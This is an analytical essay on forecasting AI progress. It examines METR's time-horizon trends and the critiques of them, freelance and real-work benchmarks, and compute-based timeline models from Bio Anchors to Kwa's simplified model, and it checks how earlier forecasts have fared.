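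The data relating time to difficulty end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same line. If difficulty barely rose between a week and several months, horizons could rise quickly through that range with little improvement in the AI. If it rose steeply, horizons could stall for years while AI kept getting better.

It isn't clear what a horizon of years would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job independently, or only with as much feedback as a manager would normally give. None of METR's tasks involved several rounds of interaction with a human, so its results don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

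Human time is a weaker measure for some other kinds of work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that gap stayed constant, it would only delay the milestones. But a time horizon means little where human time doesn't predict whether an AI will succeed, even if the trend is regular. In the same paper, human time barely predicted which video-understanding tasks an AI could do. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

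### Why a slope can be right when the levels are wrong

METR treats the average human time for each task as exact. In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. This uncertainty comes from failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks that nobody completed, for which METR had to estimate a time.

Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish the task.

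The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every variation, because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. A systematic error of a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between people, would move the whole line by 1.2 doublings. That would shift each milestone by about four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by six months if they double every five.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers took on the harder tasks, a bias that would change the slope. Suppose it halved the human times for the longest tasks and left the shortest unchanged. Correcting for it would raise the best horizon from 27 hours to 54. Growth since GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would then be 9.9 doublings in 44 months instead of 8.9, so the average doubling time would be 4.5 months instead of 5.

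The slope is much less robust to a change in the horizon's definition. People fail at long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. There is good reason to distrust the 1.9-month figure, because the testers often failed for irrelevant reasons, and METR gives their failures little weight for that reason. Still, comparing AI with human reliability is sensible, and it more than triples the apparent speed.

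### Witkin's critique and METR's replies

Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the harshest critique, argues that the benchmark has so many flaws that people should discard it. METR had not commented when the article appeared. In January 2026, Kwa published a general response to critics that covers many of the same points without naming Witkin.

They largely agree that the tasks are unrealistic. A program grades every task, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves dealing with other agents. METR scored its tasks for "messiness" in its original study, and no model at the time passed more than 30% of the messier half. Kwa adds that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so a benchmark like METR's will tend to overestimate performance on real work.

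Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 task families in METR's main set. Of those, eleven had published solutions and another ten had public tasks. But excluding public tasks lowered METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 by less than half.

Witkin mainly criticizes how METR measured human completion times. METR used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task, by engineers it had recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but the bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task, so most earned more by working slowly. METR's staff solved some problems from its own codebase 5 to 18 times faster than outside engineers similar to those it had recruited.

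If all the times were inflated equally, the slope would be unaffected. Witkin argues that they probably aren't, because a specialist can save a lot of time on a long task but very little on one that takes a few seconds. As a worst case, suppose the longest times are inflated by a factor of 5 to 18 and the shortest are correct. Growth since GPT-4 would then be 4.7 to 6.5 doublings in 44 months, and the average doubling time would be 6.7 to 9.4 months instead of 5. Because today's horizon would also be shorter, a horizon of one work-year would be about five to eight years away instead of two and a half. Witkin's objection therefore matters for forecasts if the bias is close to that large.

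Some of his own evidence suggests a bias in the other direction. On tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, METR's engineers spent 25 to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing this overhead would shorten those tasks by a factor of 1.3 to 4. If overhead took up a smaller share of long tasks, growth would then look faster. The overhead might also help explain why the time humans take predicts difficulty so poorly for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

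Kwa replies that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that depends on length would have little effect on the doubling time. This argument is more convincing for the whole period since 2019 than for the recent trend, which covers a much smaller range of task lengths. Kwa also reports a colleague's concern that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 because it has so few measured times for the longer tasks.

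*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote tasks for METR and shares the worry about payment, offers a partial check on the human times. Removing every task whose human time was only an estimate hardly changed the trend. Models were still projected to reach month-long tasks before 2030 on the full trend, or 2028 on the recent one. But this doesn't test whether the measured times were too long.

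Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. He expects that uncertainty to be enormous, but ErnestScribbler found that including it widened the intervals only modestly. Neither analysis can correct for engineers who don't represent the profession. A forecaster should therefore allow for slower doubling than METR's intervals suggest, but Witkin's evidence doesn't imply that the growth isn't real.

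### Judgment-heavy and paid work

The METR researchers who scored the AI-designed evaluations in November 2026 found none of them useful, but Newsroom America also reports that the best designs had improved over the previous year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The change in the evaluation designs is ordinal, so it shows that models are getting better but not how quickly, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

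Epoch AI ran a similar trial, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings.

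Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the staff's work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The index evidently doesn't measure something that matters to an employer, though one organization's tasks are too few to show how large that gap is in general.

Results on paid freelance work are more encouraging, and show that poor performance on realistic work can improve very quickly. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's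 GPT-6 Astra.

These scores also show how much a forecast can depend on the choice of scale. Over 13 months, the best score rose by 38.8 percentage points, or 16.5-fold, and the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 27-fold. Any one of these trends could continue at the same pace, but each would give a different date for reaching a score of 90%.

| What stays constant | Time from 41.3% to 90% |
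|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 16 months |
| Percentage growth in the score per month | 4 months |
| Percentage growth in the odds per month | 10 months |

The score can't keep growing at a constant rate, since it would soon pass 100%. But two measurements aren't enough to choose between the other two scales, and nothing about freelance work makes either more natural.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

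Most of these criticisms suggest that trend lines exaggerate what AI can do. But Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolating from current abilities tends to understate future progress. Erdil cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng showing what AI could do. It didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which had become prominent AI abilities by 2025. People who expected only better versions of the 2016 systems would have missed most of what followed.

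Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. Acemoglu assumes that automation will be profitable for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. If costs there fall by 15%, productivity on those tasks rises by about 18%, and total output rises by roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that only improves on today's language models. But the estimate leaves out tasks that AI learns to do later, which Erdil expects to produce most of the economic gains.

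When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, there is almost no trend to extrapolate. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the first Remote Labor Index results would have predicted decades of slow progress. METR's task set has a related limitation. METR mostly chooses tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and leaves out more distant abilities until models get closer to them.

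Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. Programming is one of these, so Erdil's argument gives no reason to expect METR's horizons to grow faster than they have. The argument applies to the breadth of AI's effects, which a forecast based on today's abilities could greatly underestimate. But we can't tell from past surprises which abilities will come next or when. Erdil would estimate this from what each task requires, starting with the computation and data a human brain uses to learn it.

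## Compute models of when transformative AI arrives

Ajeya Cotra developed the compute model known as Bio Anchors while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimates when a developer could afford that much. Later models have changed both steps, but they all still need a figure for the compute required, which nobody can measure in advance.

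### The requirement in Bio Anchors

Cotra reasoned that a virtual human, able to do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person, would be transformative. The human brain shows that such a system is possible and suggests how much computation it might need to run. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each firing about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 arithmetic operations (FLOP), the brain runs at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

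Cotra guessed that an artificial model would need about ten times as much computation as the human brain. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the requirement by a factor of 10, but human designs tend to be around 100 times worse than nature's. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra gave the example of eyes, which capture more detail than cameras and take less energy to make. The model would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and, if it had the proportions of existing neural networks, would contain about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

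The cost of training such a model is

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the FLOP the model uses per second of human-speed activity, and P is its number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples it needs, estimated from how data needs have grown with the size of existing models. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. A language model gets feedback on every word, but a program learning the video game StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes to find out whether it won.

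In one worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts nine hours, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's own median for this case is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, calculated from ranges for the inputs instead of single values.

Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years. H could be long because a transformative model probably has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected animals for that ability over generations, so a developer might have to watch a model for months or years to tell whether it learns well. But H may still be short, because human raters can reward good steps early and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

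In one of Cotra's calculations, a fraction q of the training goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody has measured q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 multiplies the compute requirement by about 150,000.

Cotra therefore used three versions of the brain-sized network, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three other anchors:

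- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude, mainly because AI systems need far more data than people do.
- The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It assumes a horizon of years.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each with the brainpower of a tiny worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

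Cotra then ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and assigned less probability to those up to 10²⁷, because companies could already afford such runs and would have profited from a transformative AI. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

### When supply reaches the requirement

The date follows from a simple formula:

years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude

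Cotra assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After that, according to Epoch AI's summary of the inputs, spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years. These trends add about 0.15, 0.12 and 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.39 in total, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

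The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Five years of algorithmic progress reduce this to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP, which is 7.3 orders of magnitude above the 2025 supply. At 0.39 orders of magnitude per year, closing that gap takes about 19 years, until 2044. The same calculation gives a date for each anchor.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms | Affordable at steady growth |
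|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | 2027 |
| Network, short horizon (about 30 seconds) | 20% | 10³¹ FLOP | 2035 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 2041 |
| Network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2044 |
| Network, long horizon (about a year) | 15% | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2053 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2060 |
| None of these is enough | 10% | higher | not this century |

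Cotra's full model limits spending to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which would slow growth from the early 2040s and delay the long-horizon date by about six years and the evolution date by about ten. It also sets limits on hardware and algorithms, and gives each anchor a wide distribution around its median. The combined forecast gives an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

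At this growth rate, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by 2.6 years. Cotra told Filan that the distribution for the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude, or more than half a century of growth. An error in the growth rate changes every date in proportion, and Cotra's rate for algorithmic progress turned out to be far too low.

Cotra called the choice of weights the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Equal weights gave a similar median but quite different chances of transformative AI within five or ten years, and those near-term chances mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

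### Replacing the anchor and adding feedback

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws. It uses a hypothetical judge who has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. If the text is human-written, a perfect judge gains evidence at an average rate equal to the model's excess loss, which is its loss minus the lowest achievable loss. Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.157 per token by Besiroglu's formula, so the judge can reach odds of ten to one after ln 10 ÷ 0.157, or about 15 tokens.

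A better model could fool the judge for longer. If nobody could distinguish its scientific papers from a human scientist's, it could presumably do much of a scientist's work, so the compute needed to reach that point is a rough upper limit on what transformative AI requires. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the excess loss has to fall to 0.00023, which by the same formula takes about 10¹⁶ times Chinchilla's compute. Real readers aren't perfect judges, and if they need ten times as much text as a perfect judge, the requirement falls by 5.6 orders of magnitude. The approach avoids guessing how brains compare with computers, but it depends heavily on guesses about readers and on a scaling law holding far beyond its data.

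Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a version of Bio Anchors in 2023 that added a feedback loop. As effective compute rises, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including tasks in hardware and software research, and the faster research makes effective compute grow faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. The model still requires an estimate of the compute needed to automate all tasks, and it adds an estimate of how much less compute would automate the first substantial share.

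GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, extends the feedback to the whole economy. In the model, automation raises output, and investors put part of the extra output into more chips. GATE therefore calculates spending on compute instead of extrapolating it from a trend, but it still takes the compute needed for full automation as an input.

### The AI Futures Model and a shorter version

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the AI Futures Model, which represents the workings of an AI company in more detail. In the model, AI gradually takes over coding, which speeds up research, and progress speeds up further once AI also has better research taste than the best humans. The original version used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. The forecaster chose the time horizon such an AI would need, then extrapolated the relation between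 horizon and effective compute to find when AI would reach it.

By August 2026, the team had added two alternatives, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up human engineers. They also changed the model to reflect that better algorithms only help once someone trains a new AI with them. Lifland and colleagues note that this change makes very fast acceleration less likely.

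The model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reduces it to eight parameters and two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(ln CS − ln E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it grows. L is human research labor and C is compute, so CS is effective compute. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. The numbers α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, and a higher β means further improvements get harder more quickly. Dividing L by 1 − f accounts for people concentrating on the tasks AI can't do. When AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor.

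In the model, v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa guessed that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2. To go from half of tasks to 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v), which ranges from about 1,000 to 240 million. The model starts with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, because software improves 5-fold and compute grows 2.6-fold. At that rate, the increase takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa's estimate of the share of tasks AI could already do in January 2026 has a high end of one half. Starting from that share, AI would reach 99% between late 2028 and mid-2033.

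The full model's median is 2032, so most of the result comes from dividing a guessed gap by a growth rate, as in Bio Anchors. The feedback has a modest effect. Going from half to 99% automation gives each remaining task 50 times as much labor, but with α at 0.2, a typical value in Kwa's range, this makes research only about 2.2 times as fast.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A possible stall is a large exception for a forecast that extrapolates trends. Kwa also took some of the model's inputs from other timeline models, so its agreement with the AI Futures Model is only weak evidence for either. The model probably can't be tested on earlier data, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

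The models differ in what they measure, but for each one, someone had to guess the inputs that mark the milestone.

| Model | Measured | Guessed | Assumed by the model's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Past hardware prices, efficiency gains in image recognition, data needs of existing networks | Brain's processing speed, horizon length, weights | Transformative AI is one large trained model and arrives once affordable |
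| Direct Approach | Loss of existing models | Length of text that matters, skill of human judges | The scaling law continues, and indistinguishable writing implies similar ability |
| Davidson's model | Past growth in compute and research | Compute for full automation and for the first substantial share | Automated tasks speed up research |
| GATE | Economic output and investment | Compute for full automation, how quickly investment can adjust | Automation pays for more compute |
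| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, revenue, some data on engineers' speed | Level that marks an automated coder, future changes in doubling time, effect of research taste | Automation of coding can reach 100% |
| METR's short version | Recent growth in compute | Present share of automation, v, returns to research | Automation approaches 100% without reaching it |

### Whether the brain is a guide to the requirement

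Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that biological anchors provide no information about how much compute transformative AI will require, because evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in very different ways. The compute evolution used is a guide to how much researchers will need only if the two searches are related, and nobody has shown how they are.

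A graph of computing power can be perfectly regular and still lead to a wrong forecast, because it doesn't show how much computing power human-level AI needs. Yudkowsky makes this argument in an imagined conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who defends such a graph. Forecasts from the 1990s, based on when a brain's worth of computing would become cheap, tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thinks these forecasts were too early because they left out the cost of finding the right program to run.

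Yudkowsky also doubts that the only effect of better methods is to reduce the compute a task needs. The review *Bio Anchors* quotes the example of a hypothetical program that plays professional-level Go using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. If better algorithms had only halved the compute needed every 2.5 to 3.3 years, that program should have been possible. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train deep networks.

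Cotra defends using the brain as a reference point by arguing that the alternatives are worse. People who extrapolate from what AI has achieved so far disagree about what to count, and Cotra had heard estimates from a couple of years to a thousand. Reasoning from the brain gives a narrower range. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method more modestly, accepting most of the specific criticisms but still valuing it for setting limits. Epoch AI likewise describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route, so its date is a soft upper bound if developers find a method that needs less compute.

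That is a reasonable answer to someone who is sure transformative AI is centuries away. It doesn't justify the median of 2052, which depends on where the compute requirement falls between the limits. Even the upper limit is uncertain, because repeating evolution would also require a suitable environment, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the animals' nervous systems.

Astral Codex Ten notes that AI has so far improved without the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected, although he was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's. It also argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds without being transformative. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is how long a model must act before it gets feedback in training, while METR's is how long the finished model's tasks take people. Developers train language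 models largely to predict the next token, and those models can now complete some tasks that take people a day. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training carries over to longer work, which would favor the lower compute requirements.

### Which time horizon makes an automated coder

The AI Futures Project based its requirement on AI instead of biology, but the requirement was still hard to set. Eli Lifland thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of 125 years. Kokotajlo's figure was three years, but in April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that he had cut it to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

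In the same update, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The cut was one reason, but the team had also switched to METR's new task set and added recent models, and Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three work-years to one and lowered the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the effect of each change can be roughly calculated. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, which is 12.3 doublings short of three work-years and 10.7 short of one. At four months per doubling, the cut brings the date forward by about six months. The shorter doubling time brings a horizon of three work-years forward by about 18 months. Lifland's median also moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although only Kokotajlo cut the requirement. The cut was therefore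 probably the smaller cause.

Still, it is worrying that a requirement could fall by two-thirds because of one model. If Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon suggested, that is a good reason to think a shorter horizon would be enough. But its long horizon was already part of the trend, so also lowering the requirement because of that horizon would count the same evidence twice.

How much the requirement matters depends on how the doubling time changes. The table gives the time to reach each requirement if the horizon starts at 1.2 hours and the first doubling takes four months.

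| Each later doubling takes | 1 work-year | 3 work-years | 125 work-years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | 29 months | 34 months | 40 months |
| the same time | 43 months | 49 months | 71 months | never |
| 10% more time than the last | 71 months | 89 months | 176 months | never |

If doublings keep getting faster, Kokotajlo's cut brings the date forward by only two months, and Lifland's 125 years delays it by only seven months compared with the one-year figure. If doublings slow down, the same disagreement makes a difference of almost nine years. METR notes that changing this one aspect of the AI Futures Model could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

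Another objection to the requirement, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, was that METR tests models with fairly basic tools, while a company would build better ones that break large projects into smaller steps and catch errors early. An AI with those tools might be able to automate coding at a much shorter measured horizon. The reply was that METR had since tested other tools, but that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable.

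Lifland and colleagues now say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, with a doubling time of five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

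Here the requirement matters much less. Using the full model's figure of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters more, since estimates of it ranged from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in an Anthropic staff survey, which give 45 months and 13 months respectively. Relying more on today's uplift is an improvement, because researchers can find better ways to measure it but can't measure what a future automated coder will need.

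The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue all produced similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement deserves some weight because the three methods differ at the most doubtful step, but they share the rest of the model, and the same people chose the inputs.

### Curves that reach infinity

In 2025, the pseudonymous writer titotal criticized the use of this kind of accelerating curve in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One version of that forecast made each doubling of the time horizon 10% faster than the last. Titotal argued that this curve had little empirical support and that its mathematical form meant it would reach infinity whatever the data showed.

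The 40-month limit in the table above supports the second point. With the same four-month first doubling, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks today would reach a one-year horizon in about 36 months, compared with 27 for an AI that starts at 1.2 hours. Reducing the starting horizon by a factor of more than 4,000 therefore delays the date by only nine months. The forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve and little on what AI can do now.

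The AI Futures Project has a reason for expecting such a curve. If some future AI outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, so the trend has to reach infinity at a finite date. One of its researchers illustrated this with two straight lines. A person's performance on a task starts at h₀ and improves by h for each hour of work, while an AI's starts higher, at a₀, but improves by only a. The person catches up after

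t = (a₀ − h₀)/(h − a)

Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and the person gains 1 point an hour. If the AI gains 0.5 points an hour, the person catches up after 20 hours. At 0.9 points, catching up takes 100 hours, and at 0.99 it takes 1,000. If the AI gains a full point an hour, the person never catches up. A steady rise in the AI's hourly gain therefore makes the horizon, the time the person needs to catch up, grow faster and faster.

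One reader, a physicist, objected that superhuman ability doesn't require an infinite horizon. An engineer might spend about ten years of a career writing software, so an AI that reliably handles ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Chess programs beat every human even though they can't solve infinitely long puzzles. The reader also doubted the straight lines, because AI's results tend to level off as it gets more computing time.

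The toy model gives a causal reason why horizons might accelerate. But its horizon is the point where a person overtakes the AI, whereas METR's is the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. METR's measure can stay finite even when AI is better than people at everything. The toy model also doesn't explain why each doubling would be 10% faster rather than 2%, or predict when *a* will reach *h*.

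*AI 2027* also answered titotal more generally, pointing out that people who reject such models have to rely on unaided intuition. That is a fair reply to anyone who gives a confident date without a model. But the 10% was itself an intuition, and using a curve to turn it into a date doesn't make it more reliable. The model does make the intuition explicit, so critics can see how much depends on it.

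### How many inputs do the work

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors is an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computing) will continue. If it does, even an absurdly high compute requirement eventually becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it is still useful to calculate when transformative AI would arrive under this one.

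Nostalgebraist is partly right. If hardware prices stopped falling in 2025 and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, including the limit on spending, the medium-horizon requirement would become affordable in about 2062 instead of 2044, and the evolution requirement after 2100 instead of in about 2070. Hardware matters most for the highest requirements because spending reaches its limit before they become affordable. Before 2040, spending adds more to the growth in compute than hardware does.

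The broader criticism, that one or two inputs determine the answer, holds up better. Kokotajlo changed only the distribution for the compute requirement in Cotra's model, using one that seemed more reasonable to him, and got a median of about 2030. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected somewhat faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but much slower growth in spending and slower improvement in hardware. Together, their forecasts would move Cotra's median to about 2090, 60 years later than Kokotajlo's.

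*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the growth of supply. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized the model for using single values for the speed of hardware and algorithmic progress. The model's range of dates therefore left out an important source of uncertainty and was probably too narrow.

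### Causes and parameters

Compute models improve on a bare trend line by giving reasons for the growth in supply. Companies spend more on compute because they expect it to pay off, and a limit on spending, such as 1% of GDP, gives a reason for that growth to slow at a particular point. In Davidson's model and its successors, feedback speeds up progress as AI takes over research.

They give much less reason to believe any particular requirement. No theory explains why a network with a nine-hour training horizon would transform the economy, or why an AI with a one-year horizon could replace a company's engineers. Forecasters use these numbers to extrapolate from conditions they have observed to ones nobody has, so much of the extrapolation is now built into the parameters. In METR's short version, it is built into the parameter v. Kwa assumes that automation will keep the same relationship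 to effective compute up to 99%, although AI had automated at most half of research tasks at the time.

The most useful models have parameters that researchers can check before the milestone. Kwa suggests estimating v from repeated studies of how much AI helps researchers, or from the number of tasks AI takes over each year. Kokotajlo's August estimate implies an uplift of 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June, so a large error should show up well before anyone builds an automated coder. Cotra's horizon length is harder to check, because a developer might discover the right value only by training a transformative AI.

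## How earlier forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI before the AI arrives, but most of these forecasts also include shorter-term predictions, such as how fast compute will grow or how well AI will do on a given test. Enough time has passed to check these predictions for several forecasts. Bio Anchors and most expert panels predicted slower progress than occurred, while the best-known aggressive scenario predicted somewhat faster progress.

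### Bio Anchors after six years

Astral Codex Ten's post-mortem of Bio Anchors relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's version of the model with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (By coincidence, training compute alone also grew 3.6-fold.) They were close on spending and hardware prices, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. They made a fairly small mistake by ignoring the growing length of training runs, and a big one by putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was 200%, or a factor of 3.0.

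The table shows how long it would take to cross Bio Anchors' twelve orders of magnitude at each growth rate. The middle rows correct one input at a time.

| Inputs | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8× a year | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only training compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
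| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

With 2020 as the starting year, the two corrections move the date from about 2042 to about 2032, and the correction for algorithms accounts for most of that change. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra's own date was later still, partly because her inputs for the years after 2025 imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take about 30 years.

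Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image classifiers. It found that matching AlexNet, a program from 2012, took 1/44 as much compute by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered the figure, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than they would on a transformative AI, which they can't optimize directly because nobody has trained one. Even without that adjustment, the gap would have taken about 18 years to close.

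Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained at the frontier. Cotra's model therefore had a problem beyond simple parameter uncertainty, because it extrapolated its rate of algorithmic progress from an old standard in image recognition to the best language models. Cotra said this was the input she had studied least, but the model's probabilities didn't reflect that, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely.

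Astral Codex Ten still argues that the approach held up well, since correcting one number would have brought the forecast close to current ones. This is true of the growth in effective compute, the half of the model that can be checked, but the estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires remains untested. The corrected date of 2030 matches other forecasters' current views, which is much weaker confirmation than matching an actual event.

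Some critics consider this verdict too generous. They accept that a chain of rough guesses can work when each guess is roughly right. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7. But the method fails if one of the numbers has no real connection to the question. The critics think the evolution anchor has this problem, because almost all the computation it counts took place in tiny worms and is therefore weak evidence about how evolution produced human intelligence.

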